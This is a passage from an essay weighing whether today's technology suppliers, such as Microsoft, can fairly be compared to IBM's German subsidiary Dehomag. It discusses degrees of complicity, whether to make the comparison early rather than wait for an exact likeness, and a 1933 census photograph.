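The best answer to the charge of trivialising is Lepora and Goodin's distinction between how bad a wrong is and the accomplice's own responsibility and contribution. Two suppliers can resemble each other in what they knew and how freely they acted, while the wrongs they assisted differ enormously. The historian Sherman Dorn similarly says that ranking the horror of genocides is useless, but that people can learn from their patterns. A critic may therefore say that Microsoft, like IBM, failed to ask what a subsidiary's customer was doing, but she should not conclude that Microsoft is as guilty as a company whose machines the SS used in the camps. If she needs only the resemblance, the Lafarge case is often the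 better comparison, because a court has already judged it and it doesn't suggest that anyone is a Nazi.

### Whether an exact likeness is too much to ask

The opposite complaint is that these distinctions become an excuse. No future wrong will match an old one on every feature, so a defender can always find a row of the table where the two differ. Bunk's *It Can Happen Here* argues that the Holocaust museum makes nonsense of "never again" in this way. Rothberg quotes the journalist Masha Gessen, who compared Gaza to a Nazi ghetto in 2023, as saying that the reason to compare is "to prevent what we know can happen from happening". Waiting for an exact likeness would mean making the comparison after the people it might have saved are dead.

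That is a strong argument for making the comparison early, and it also shows which stage of the Nazi period to use. For a company with a new police contract, the fairer comparison is Dehomag in 1933, when there were no death camps. Defenders of today's suppliers often point out that nothing the suppliers do resembles Auschwitz in 1943, but that compares a company at the start of its work with a much later stage.

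A comparison made early is bound to be uncertain, though. Many governments collect data on religion, and very few go on to commit genocide. Allen notes that German censuses had asked about religion long before Hitler. Someone who studies only the worst cases will expect a catastrophe from every such database and will nearly always be wrong. Past cases can show us a danger without showing how likely it is, so a vague resemblance is a reason to ask the customer questions. Refusing the work requires stronger evidence, such as answers that make no sense or a customer that has already begun to persecute the people it wants to count.

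A 1933 photograph from the German census bureau shows women working under a board of tabulation instructions, on which the number 3 stands for Jews. The government had organised a boycott of Jewish shops that April, so anyone setting up the machines that summer had good reason to ask why it wanted to count Jews.
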